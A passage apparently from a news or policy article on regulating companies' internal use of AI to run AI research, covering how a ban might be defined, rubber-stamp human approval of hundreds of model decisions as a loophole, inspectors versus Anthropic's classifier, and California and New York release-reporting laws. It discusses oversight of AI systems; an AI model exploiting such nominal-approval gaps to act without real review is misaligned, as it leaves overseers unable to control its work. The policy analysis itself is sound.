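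Lawmakers would also have to define what they were banning. AI already writes training code and suggests experiments, so a ban on all such help would stop much of the work the companies now do. A narrower ban might apply only when a model chooses and runs the research without human approval, but a company could comply by having someone approve hundreds of decisions a day without reading them. But inspectors would have an easier job than Anthropic's classifier, because they could interview staff, read logs and see what the company's chips were doing.

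Existing laws mostly concern release. According to the AI Futures post, California requires large developers to publish a report with risk assessments before they release a frontier model, and New York will do the same from the start of 2027. California also requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't require permission for that use. When release brings more duties than internal use, a company has one more reason not to release a model. A modest change would be to require the same safety tests before a company uses a model for AI research as before it sells the model. The tests would delay that research use, and the company could no longer avoid them by not releasing the model.
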